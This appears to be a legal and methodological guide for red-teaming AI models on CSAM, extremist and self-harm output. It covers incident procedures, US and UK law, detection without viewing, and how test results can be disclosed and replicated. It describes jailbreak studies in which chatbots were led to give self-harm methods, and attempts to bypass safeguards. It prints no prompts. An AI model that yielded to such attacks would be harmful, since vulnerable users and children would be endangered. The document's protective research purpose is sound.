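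1. Stop the test. Cancel every prompt in the queue, because test software may keep generating images while the tester decides what to do.
2. Do not copy the image. This rules out screenshots, downloads and sending it to a colleague for a second opinion. The tester does not need to be sure that it is illegal.
3. Restrict access. Lock the folder or account and pause backups and cloud syncing, but do not delete anything yet.
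4. Write down the time and time zone, the product and version, the account, the request number and who saw the output. Identify the prompt by its log number, and keep the image and any thumbnail out of the note.
5. Call the criminal lawyer named in the test plan and describe the image in words.
6. Report it through the channel the lawyer confirms. In the United States this may be the police, the FBI or NCMEC's CyberTipline. In the UK it is the police or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).
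7. Delete the file or hand it over, as the lawyer or the police advise. Include copies in logs and backups, and record what happened to each.

An outside tester who reports an image may be confessing to a crime, so they should speak to a lawyer before reporting it. The team should hire the lawyer before the test starts, since a tester who spends two weeks looking for a lawyer after finding an image may no longer be able to claim that they acted promptly. The Stanford teaching slides *Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (Stamos, 2026) similarly advise companies to contact NCMEC early and involve lawyers who know this area.

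### Whether to delete the image or keep it

Deleting an illegal image produced by a test may destroy evidence, but keeping it may be a crime. Section 2252A(d) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title provides a defence to a possession charge for a tester who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys or reports them, and shows them to nobody except law enforcement.

A tester could lose this defence by showing the picture to a supervisor. Sending a copy to NCMEC is also risky, because federal law describes NCMEC as a private nonprofit, not a law enforcement agency. Some image generators return four pictures at a time, so a single prompt could put the tester over the defence's limit on the number of pictures. Testers should request one picture at a time where the product allows it.

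Destroying an image can still be legally risky despite the defence, because another federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1519, punishes anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation, including one they only expect. In 2007 prosecutors charged Philip Russell, a Connecticut lawyer, with obstruction after he destroyed a laptop that contained a church choirmaster's sexual images of boys. He pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of concealing a felony.

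A tester who promptly deletes one accidental synthetic image and records the deletion is in a much better position than Russell, because obstruction requires intent to obstruct. If the image might show a real child, reporting it is the better choice, since the child may need help and the police may need the file. Deleting the tester's copy loses little evidence if the model is an online service, since the company behind it probably has its own copy, but if the model runs on the tester's computer, that file may be the only one.

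Reporting may give the police evidence of production or receipt, offences the defence does not cover. Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge someone who promptly reported a single accident, but no federal policy rules it out.

### Who must report in the United States

*Reporting requirements of providers* (U.S. Code, section 2258A) requires a provider that learns of apparent CSAM to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, but does not require it to search for such material. For these rules, *Definitions* (section 2258E) limits "provider" to electronic communication and remote computing services. That definition probably covers a company that runs a public chatbot, but not an academic or journalist who uses one.

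| Question | Provider | Outside researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must they report? | Yes, to NCMEC | Not under section 2258A |
| What is the fine for knowingly and wilfully failing to report? | Up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that; less for services with under 100 million monthly users | None under section 2258A |
| Can they keep the image? | They must preserve the contents of the report for a year | Keeping it forfeits the possession defence |
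| Does the law protect them when they report? | Yes, from most civil claims and criminal charges | No general immunity |
| Does the law protect them for generating the image? | No | No |

Researchers may have reporting duties under state law. Some states require computer technicians, or professionals who work with children, to report abuse images they come across.

Section 2258A makes no exception for images that a provider's own staff produce in a test, so a developer that is a provider may have to report a possible crime by its own red-teamer, although the section lets it decide whether to name the person. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model that the company has not released and runs only on an internal machine.

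The offences that trigger the duty to report include those in section 2252A, which covers realistic synthetic images, but not those in section 1466A of the U.S. Code, which covers obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children. A company therefore does not have to report an obscene cartoon of an invented child, even though possessing the cartoon can be a crime.

Section 2258B of the U.S. Code protects providers and their employees and agents from claims and charges that arise from reporting or preserving the material. It does not protect the employee who wrote the prompt. Providers can lose the protection through intentional misconduct, malice or certain kinds of recklessness. According to the text on Lexaris, a database of legislation, providers must let as few employees as possible see the images and must permanently destroy them if a law enforcement agency asks.

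The U.S. REPORT Act (*Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act*, 2024) increased the time providers must preserve reported material from 90 days to one year. Providers must store the material securely. They may keep it longer to reduce online child sexual exploitation, but the law does not specify whether that includes using it to improve a safety filter. They may disclose the reported images only to NCMEC, to law enforcement or in response to legal process, so a company cannot send an image back to an outside tester to discuss what went wrong.

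The REPORT Act also gave immunity to NCMEC's contractors and to people who report images of themselves as children. The Act does not mention researchers, although Congress could have protected them in the same way.

### What the British memorandum allows

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the National Police Chiefs' Council explains when prosecutors will accept the English defence of making an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Both bodies signed this version in November 2022, and the Service's *National protocols and agreements with other agencies* lists no later one.

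Under the memorandum, the person must show that they made the image in the course of an identified role or duty. Prosecutors will also consider how quickly the person reported it, whether they stored it securely and whether they made more copies than necessary. Someone who reports an image on a website, for example, does not need to look through the rest of the site. By the same reasoning, a tester should not run the prompt again to see whether the model repeats the failure.

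The memorandum is clearer than American law about preserving evidence. A responsible person acting in a professional capacity may take reasonable steps to preserve log files, mailboxes and even a copy of a disc. If those steps are necessary and proportionate, prosecution will not be in the public interest. When a test fails by accident, the existing logs will usually be enough, so the tester usually shouldn't copy the whole disc.

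Prosecutors accept a report to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as a report to a relevant authority. The IWF's analysts assess every report by hand, according to its *Our MOU, the law and assessing content*, so the tester does not have to decide whether the image is illegal. But the IWF mainly finds and removes material online, so if the image exists only in a private test account, the lawyer may prefer to report it to the police. A company should also check whether it has to report to the National Crime Agency under the Online Safety Act 2023.

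The memorandum does not mention AI testing. It warns that anyone who seeks out such material with "no legitimate duty to do so" is liable to prosecution. An employee following a written safety procedure has a much better claim to a legitimate duty than a volunteer investigating a chatbot at home. The memorandum also covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, so a tester whose test produces a cartoon would have to rely on the separate "legitimate reason" defence.

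One passage that could be more useful to companies allows officers acting for a chief officer or the National Crime Agency to give an organisation written authority in advance if its work often requires it to make indecent images. The police would not investigate people who kept to the conditions. The passage seems to have been written for handling existing images, so using it for deliberate generation would stretch its apparent purpose. A company could still ask for written authority to cover accidental outputs while it waits for the technology testing defence.

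### Finding CSAM without looking at it

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) shows how researchers can investigate CSAM without viewing it. The study examined LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION-5B contains captions and links for more than five billion images, but not the images themselves.

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the method to Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). His team started with the links most likely to lead to sexual images and sent those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks pictures against the fingerprints of known abuse images. Microsoft's system fetched each picture, so the researchers did not have to download it.

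The researchers sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff were allowed to look at the images and confirm what they showed. The researchers then searched the dataset for similar entries and sent those to PhotoDNA too. To find uncatalogued images, they ran a classifier made by Thorn in a temporary cloud environment. NCMEC also supplied exact fingerprints to compare with those already listed in the dataset.

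Researchers found more than 1,000 verified abuse images. The real number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links they checked no longer worked. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* confirms that the researchers did not view abuse content and that they reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

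The classifier was probably the riskiest step legally, because the temporary system presumably had to load the pictures even though nobody looked at them. Red-teamers could similarly let software flag an output and have an authorised organisation examine it. They could not rely on PhotoDNA in the same way, because a newly generated image will not match any known one. Testers would also still have caused the model to produce the output, even if it was hidden from them.

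Cleaning the dataset was also difficult because, Thiel told Hendrix, the public record of changes would have listed every deleted link, giving readers a guide to the images. A tester's deletion record can cause a similar problem if it includes the prompt, which is another reason to use log numbers.

The organisation behind LAION-5B took the dataset offline, but other people still had copies. Thiel told 404 Media, a technology news site, that anyone who had downloaded all the images "absolutely" had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures. American law punishes only knowing possession. Before the study, a researcher with a copy could say they did not know it contained CSAM, but that is much harder to say now.

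### The developer who lost his Google account

Mark Russo, an independent developer, was building an app to detect nude images. To test it, he unpacked NudeNet, a public dataset of more than 700,000 pictures, in his Google Drive. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended his account on 31 July 2025 because it had found CSAM in the Drive. He lost 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps.

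Russo appealed the same day, explaining where the pictures had come from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also reported the dataset to NCMEC and the Canadian centre. Google restored his account only after a reporter asked about it, and told 404 Media that its own review should have found the upload "non-malicious".

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the NudeNet dataset contained nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected were abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The dataset had been available since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The website that hosted the dataset removed the images after the centre sent a notice.

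Russo's report led to the removal of the images but did not get his account back. Automated scanning can identify an image but not why someone has it. Stamos cites a Facebook review of 150 accounts reported to NCMEC, which estimated that more than three-quarters showed no malicious intent. Those users had mostly shared images out of outrage or as a bad joke, so the estimate is weak evidence about researchers, but it shows how often a company has to judge intent.

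A tester should therefore keep test data out of any account they need for email or business, and turn off automatic uploads. They should also screen a dataset before using it, even if hundreds of papers cite it. The Canadian centre wants ethics boards to ask where researchers' data comes from and to require reasonable steps to keep abuse images out.

### Terrorist and self-harm content

A tester should usually keep output that contains terrorist propaganda or encourages self-harm. The transcript is the best evidence of the failure, and holding it privately is rarely a crime. Section 2258A does not require providers to report either kind of content to NCMEC. The tester should still restrict access, since the material could hurt a colleague who opens it unprepared.

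Attack instructions need more care in the UK, where possessing them without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Once an answer shows that the model will help, the tester should stop, move the record to the project's secure store and delete other copies. A university researcher should also report this to the officer responsible for security-sensitive material. The plan should set a date for deleting the instructions, because an excuse based on research weakens once the research ends.

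If a tester instead finds a threat from a real person, such as another user of a public chatbot who describes an attack they are planning, the tester should call the police immediately and keep the record for them. Section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to withhold information that might help prevent an act of terrorism, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. If another user seems to be in immediate danger of suicide, the tester should contact the emergency services and the company that runs the chatbot, which may be able to identify the user.

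## Publishing results that others cannot fully check

A tester who has deleted an illegal image, or handed it to the police, cannot show it to anyone who doubts the result. Researchers usually settle such doubts by reanalysing the original data to check the first team's labels and counts, or by running the experiment again. Red-teamers often cannot share the material needed for either check.

### What another team would need

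To repeat a red-teaming study, another team needs the prompts, the outputs, the exact version of the model, the rules for scoring each output, and the raw data (a file with one line for each trial). How much a researcher can share depends on the content. In this table, "vetted" means people who have proved their identity and agreed to conditions.

| Item | CSAM | Terrorist propaganda | Attack instructions | Self-harm content |
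| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Authorised organisations only: offenders could reuse them | Vetted researchers: extremists could reuse them | Vetted researchers: attackers could reuse them | Vetted researchers: a person in crisis could reuse them |
| Outputs | No: sending them is a crime | Short extracts, quoted critically; the rest to vetted researchers | Only people with a legal excuse for holding them | Vetted researchers; public extracts with methods removed |
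| Model version | Yes, except for specialised abuse models, which naming would advertise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring rules | Yes, without examples | Yes | Yes, without technical detail | Yes, without methods |
| Raw data | Times and labels only | Yes, without transcripts | Yes, without transcripts | Yes, without transcripts |

Researchers can publish scoring rules for every kind of content, so they have no good reason to leave them out of a study. The rules can change the result. If a chatbot gives a helpline number and then describes a method of self-harm, one team might count that as a pass and another as a failure.

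Specifying the model version is hard because companies often update online products without renaming them. If a second team gets a different result, it may have found a mistake or just tested a newer model.

Once researchers delete CSAM, nobody can label it again. Before deletion, a second authorised reviewer could label a sample without seeing the first reviewer's labels, and the paper could report how often the two reviewers agreed. Using only a sample would limit the second reviewer's exposure to the images.

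Researchers can still repeat some studies fairly easily without seeing the original outputs. *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a study in which 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated how risky various questions about suicide were. The team then put each question to three chatbots 100 times. None of the chatbots answered the very high-risk questions, but ChatGPT answered one question in the next-highest risk group every time. Another team could recruit its own clinicians, write new questions at each level of risk and see whether the pattern held.

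### What the laboratories publish

Developers usually describe their own tests in a system card, a document they release with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence that use difficult conversations, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. Separate tests for users under 18 cover six areas, including self-harm, sexual content and eating disorders. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

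The main score is the percentage of replies that OpenAI's own policies allow. OpenAI took many of the test conversations from real use, so both privacy and safety concerns would make them hard to publish. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI's choice of conversations, its policies and its grading.

OpenAI warns that the tests are deliberately hard and do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. It also advises against comparing most scores with those in earlier cards, because the tests and grading change.

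It is also hard to judge how much a new model has improved. OpenAI built its main tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 5% of conversations, but not the same ones. On a test made from the old model's failures, the new model would look much safer, although both fail equally often.

Readers also need to know how many prompts a score is based on. A rise from 98% to 99% means little on 200 prompts, where the difference is two replies, but would be convincing on 20,000. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of tests, which uses a fixed list of attacks on the model's safeguards and covers topics including violence.

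Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had configured the test wrongly. HealthBench is public, so an outsider could in principle have found the mistake, but only OpenAI could find a similar one in its private tests.

Readers of a system card for an image generator need to know when its safeguards act. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes filters that check the request and any uploaded picture, and a final check on the finished image before the user sees it. If the final check catches an illegal image, the system has already made it, so a card that reported only how many illegal images reached users would leave out those that were made and then blocked.

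Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It had largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt, the instructions that its claude.ai website gives the model. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported mixed results. Undesirable replies to single harmful requests were somewhat more common than in recent Claude models, though the website's system prompt again helped.

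These admissions are more credible than another claim of improvement, because a company has little reason to invent a decline. But a business that builds its own product on the model may not use the website's instructions. Some findings are also matters of judgement. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's replies are longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, but readers cannot assess this without seeing the replies.

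Another of Anthropic's cards has about three pages each on child safety and on suicide and self-harm, but no separate section on violent extremism, which presumably falls under the general tests of harmful requests.

The public can check Anthropic's claims about political balance more easily than its claims about child safety. Its *Transparency Hub* describes an open-source test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, which anyone can run. Publishing a child-safety test the same way would give offenders a list of things to try.

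Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro reported that the model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety but did not give the thresholds. Kale and colleagues examined public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators and found cards for nine. The cards for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no tests concerning children, explicit content or CSAM. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and CSAM. Missing documentation does not prove that safeguards are missing. Kale and colleagues point out that detailed cards can also help offenders find the weakest model.

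Readers cannot use these results to rank the three companies, because OpenAI runs its main tests without the product's extra safeguards, Anthropic reports some results with its website's instructions and some without, and each company decides what counts as a failure.

Companies also publish little about the classifiers that detect new CSAM. Tech Policy Press's *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses. It suggests reporting accuracy separately for photographs and AI-generated images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for its own CSAM image classifier.

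### Why coordinated disclosure fits poorly

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to write a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. If many products share the flaw, or the manufacturer does not answer, the researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre contacts the companies and normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not they have fixed the flaw.

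Mai and colleagues argue that this system does not suit research on CSAM and NCII. No comparable body coordinates reports about the misuse of generative AI. The CERT centre, however, published a warning in April 2025 about ways to bypass the safeguards of several chatbots. It can therefore pass on some flaws that a researcher can describe in words, but this does not give it authority to receive an illegal image.

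Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the maker wants to fix the flaw. The operator of a "nudify" app makes money from what a researcher would report as a flaw. If the researcher tells the operator how a new detector recognises the app, the operator can change the app to avoid detection.

A developer can release a safer version of a model, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Researchers who wait for those copies to be fixed before publishing might never publish.

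Mai and colleagues leave four questions open:

- Whom should a researcher notify?
- How can someone verify a report without generating harmful or illegal content?
- What would lead to enforcement when the maker has no reason to cooperate?
- Should researchers release detectors openly or only to vetted people, and when?

The company that runs an online service can partly answer the second question by looking up the request in its own logs, so nobody has to repeat the request. This does not work for a model that runs on a private computer, although examining the model's internal activity may confirm what some add-on files do.

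Where a researcher should report a problem depends on who made the tool. A researcher can report a fault in a general-purpose product to its developer. For a tool built for abuse, the police and the website hosting it are better choices, because they can act without the maker's cooperation.

Researchers also have to decide how much to publish about the ways offenders avoid detection. Mai and colleagues think describing a trick already in wide use adds little risk, but inventing a new one may give offenders a new capability. They showed a draft of their paper to policy and law enforcement specialists before submitting it, and described only tools and tricks that were already public.

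### Schoene and Canca's self-harm study

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested six chatbots, counting the paid and free versions of ChatGPT separately, with one scripted conversation about suicide and another about self-harm. In each script, the user began by stating an intention to hurt themselves. According to the results table, four chatbots gave harmful information about self-harm and two did so about suicide. A practising doctor confirmed that some of this information could lead to lethal harm.

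The researchers notified OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity before publishing. According to their paper, the companies acknowledged receipt. Northeastern Global News reported in July 2025, in *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions*, that the acknowledgements were automated replies sent after several attempts to make contact, and that no company had followed up.

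Schoene and Canca withheld the prompts for their strongest attacks. They offered full transcripts to researchers who asked and had approval from an ethics board, and hoped to publish everything once the companies had fixed the flaws. Their paper still prints more of the wording than a reader needs to understand the finding. Because the companies did not reply, Schoene and Canca could find out whether the flaws had been fixed only by testing again.

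Withholding the transcripts makes some problems in the paper hard to resolve. Schoene and Canca write in the introduction that five of the six chatbots gave harmful information in at least one test, but their table shows four. The table also marks Claude as failing the self-harm test, although they write that it listed no explicit tools or methods. They acknowledge that they set no numerical threshold for failure. Readers would need the transcripts to decide whether Claude's replies were harmful.

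Even with the transcripts, a second team would still have trouble checking the results. The researchers changed some prompts slightly to suit particular chatbots, and the free ChatGPT account switched to another model when it reached its usage limit. They do not report running each script more than once, so a reader can't tell whether a failure was typical or due to chance.

Requiring ethics approval could also exclude people with good reasons to check the results. Reading a chatbot's replies normally involves no human subjects, so an American ethics board may have nothing to approve, and journalists usually have no board to ask. A written promise to store the transcripts securely and not republish them would protect the public better than requiring an approval that some of these people can't get.

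In 2026 the same researchers tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions. Most of the chatbots now resisted repeated attempts to bypass their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, according to Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. Safeguards were much weaker for other conditions, such as eating disorders. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions. The researchers again tried repeatedly to contact the companies and received no response.

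It is impossible to tell whether the 2025 disclosure contributed to the improvement. The companies may have acted on it without replying, but several of them also faced lawsuits over users' suicides. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports separate research by Transluce that also found chatbots getting better at identifying suicide risk.

### Substitutes for open replication

With tiered access, the public sees a summary, vetted researchers see more, and only authorised organisations see anything illegal. If vetted researchers can read the transcripts, they can check whether the labels are fair. But whoever holds the material may turn away critics, so someone outside the research team should decide who gets access. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. For CSAM, most researchers get nothing more than the public does, because they can't lawfully see the outputs.

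A trusted body can also keep a set of prompts sealed and run them on each company's model. The industry group MLCommons does something similar with AILuminate, a test of chatbots' written replies, by keeping about half of its 24,000 prompts private. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test. However, the prompts may not resemble what hostile users write, and a company may be able to read them in its logs after the test runs on its servers. Any illegal outputs also remain illegal even if the prompts are sealed.

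A researcher who keeps prompts secret can still prove that they were written before the test. Before testing, the researcher publishes a hash of the prompt file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. The file should include a long random string so that nobody can confirm a guess at the prompts by computing the same hash. After the test, the trusted body recomputes the hash from the file. If it matches, the researcher did not swap in harder prompts after seeing the results, though the prompts may have been unfair from the start.

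Replication by an authorised organisation is the only substitute that can directly test a finding about real CSAM. Mai and colleagues want such organisations to repeat tests that other researchers developed on lawful stand-ins, which would also show whether the stand-ins work. If the tool returns one image at a time, an authorised tester who stops at the first failure will create at most one illegal image. Suppose a study reports that a model fails in 20% of attempts. If 14 independent attempts all pass, the reported rate is doubtful, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8^14).

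A single failure would show that the model can produce such images, but not that the 20% figure is right. The public would also have to trust the organisation's account, and few organisations will be able to provide one. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

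Publishing the protocol with the prompts removed takes little work and suits every kind of study. The researcher replaces each prompt with a description of features such as its language, the number of turns and whether the user gives an age. If the researcher publishes the protocol before the test, readers can see that the rules did not change later. But small changes in a prompt's wording can turn a refusal into an answer, so another team could follow the protocol exactly and get a different result.

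An outside auditor can compare a company's published figures with its records. If the auditor checks 100 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%. This removes much of the doubt about whether the company counted correctly. But an auditor who sees only the tests a company chose to run cannot tell whether it avoided the difficult ones. In the United States, a private auditor cannot lawfully inspect CSAM outputs. Kale and colleagues add that companies may have little incentive to give auditors the access they need, and that without clear standards, mandatory disclosures could be too vague to be useful.

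For propaganda and self-harm content, a published protocol, a hash and access to the transcripts allow something close to ordinary replication. For CSAM, the same measures can show that a researcher followed the plan, but usually only an authorised organisation can confirm the result.

### A model methods statement

This statement is for an invented study of self-harm replies. A CSAM study could not offer access to its outputs on any terms. Its statement would instead name the authorised organisation that ran the test, cite the organisation's legal authority, and report how many illegal images the test produced and when they were deleted.

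> We tested whether three chatbots give harmful replies to users who mention self-harm. We used each product's phone app, with new paid accounts registered to adults in the UK, from 4 to 15 May 2026. Our data file gives the product, app version and displayed model name for every conversation. Two clinical psychologists wrote 60 prompts, 15 for each of four situations: asking for comfort, hiding an injury, asking about methods and worrying about a friend. We sent each prompt in ten new conversations per product, 1,800 in total, and reran the eleven that ended in a service error. Two trained raters scored every reply without knowing which product had written it. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged self-harm, described a method or helped the user hide an injury, even if it also gave a helpline number. They agreed on 1,692 replies (94%), and a third rater decided the rest. No rater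 worked for more than two hours a day. We calculated margins of error using the 60 prompts, not the 1,800 replies, as the sample, because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. We publish the scoring rules, a description of each prompt and the label for each conversation. We withhold the wording of the prompts and replies because it could harm a person in crisis. Researchers and journalists may read both in our university's secure store if they agree not to republish them. They need ethics approval only if their own institution requires it. A university committee that includes nobody from our team answers requests within 30 days and publishes the number it refuses. On 1 May we published a hash of the prompts and scoring rules. In June a team at another university checked the hash, chose 12 prompts at random and ran them again. It got similar results for two products and fewer harmful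 replies from the third, which its maker had updated on 2 June. On 18 May we sent each company our account names, the times of the harmful replies and a written summary. One company told us about its June update, and the other two sent only automated acknowledgements. We waited 90 days before publishing. We chose difficult prompts, so our results do not show how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. A public research council paid for the study. None of us has worked for the three companies or taken part in a lawsuit against them.
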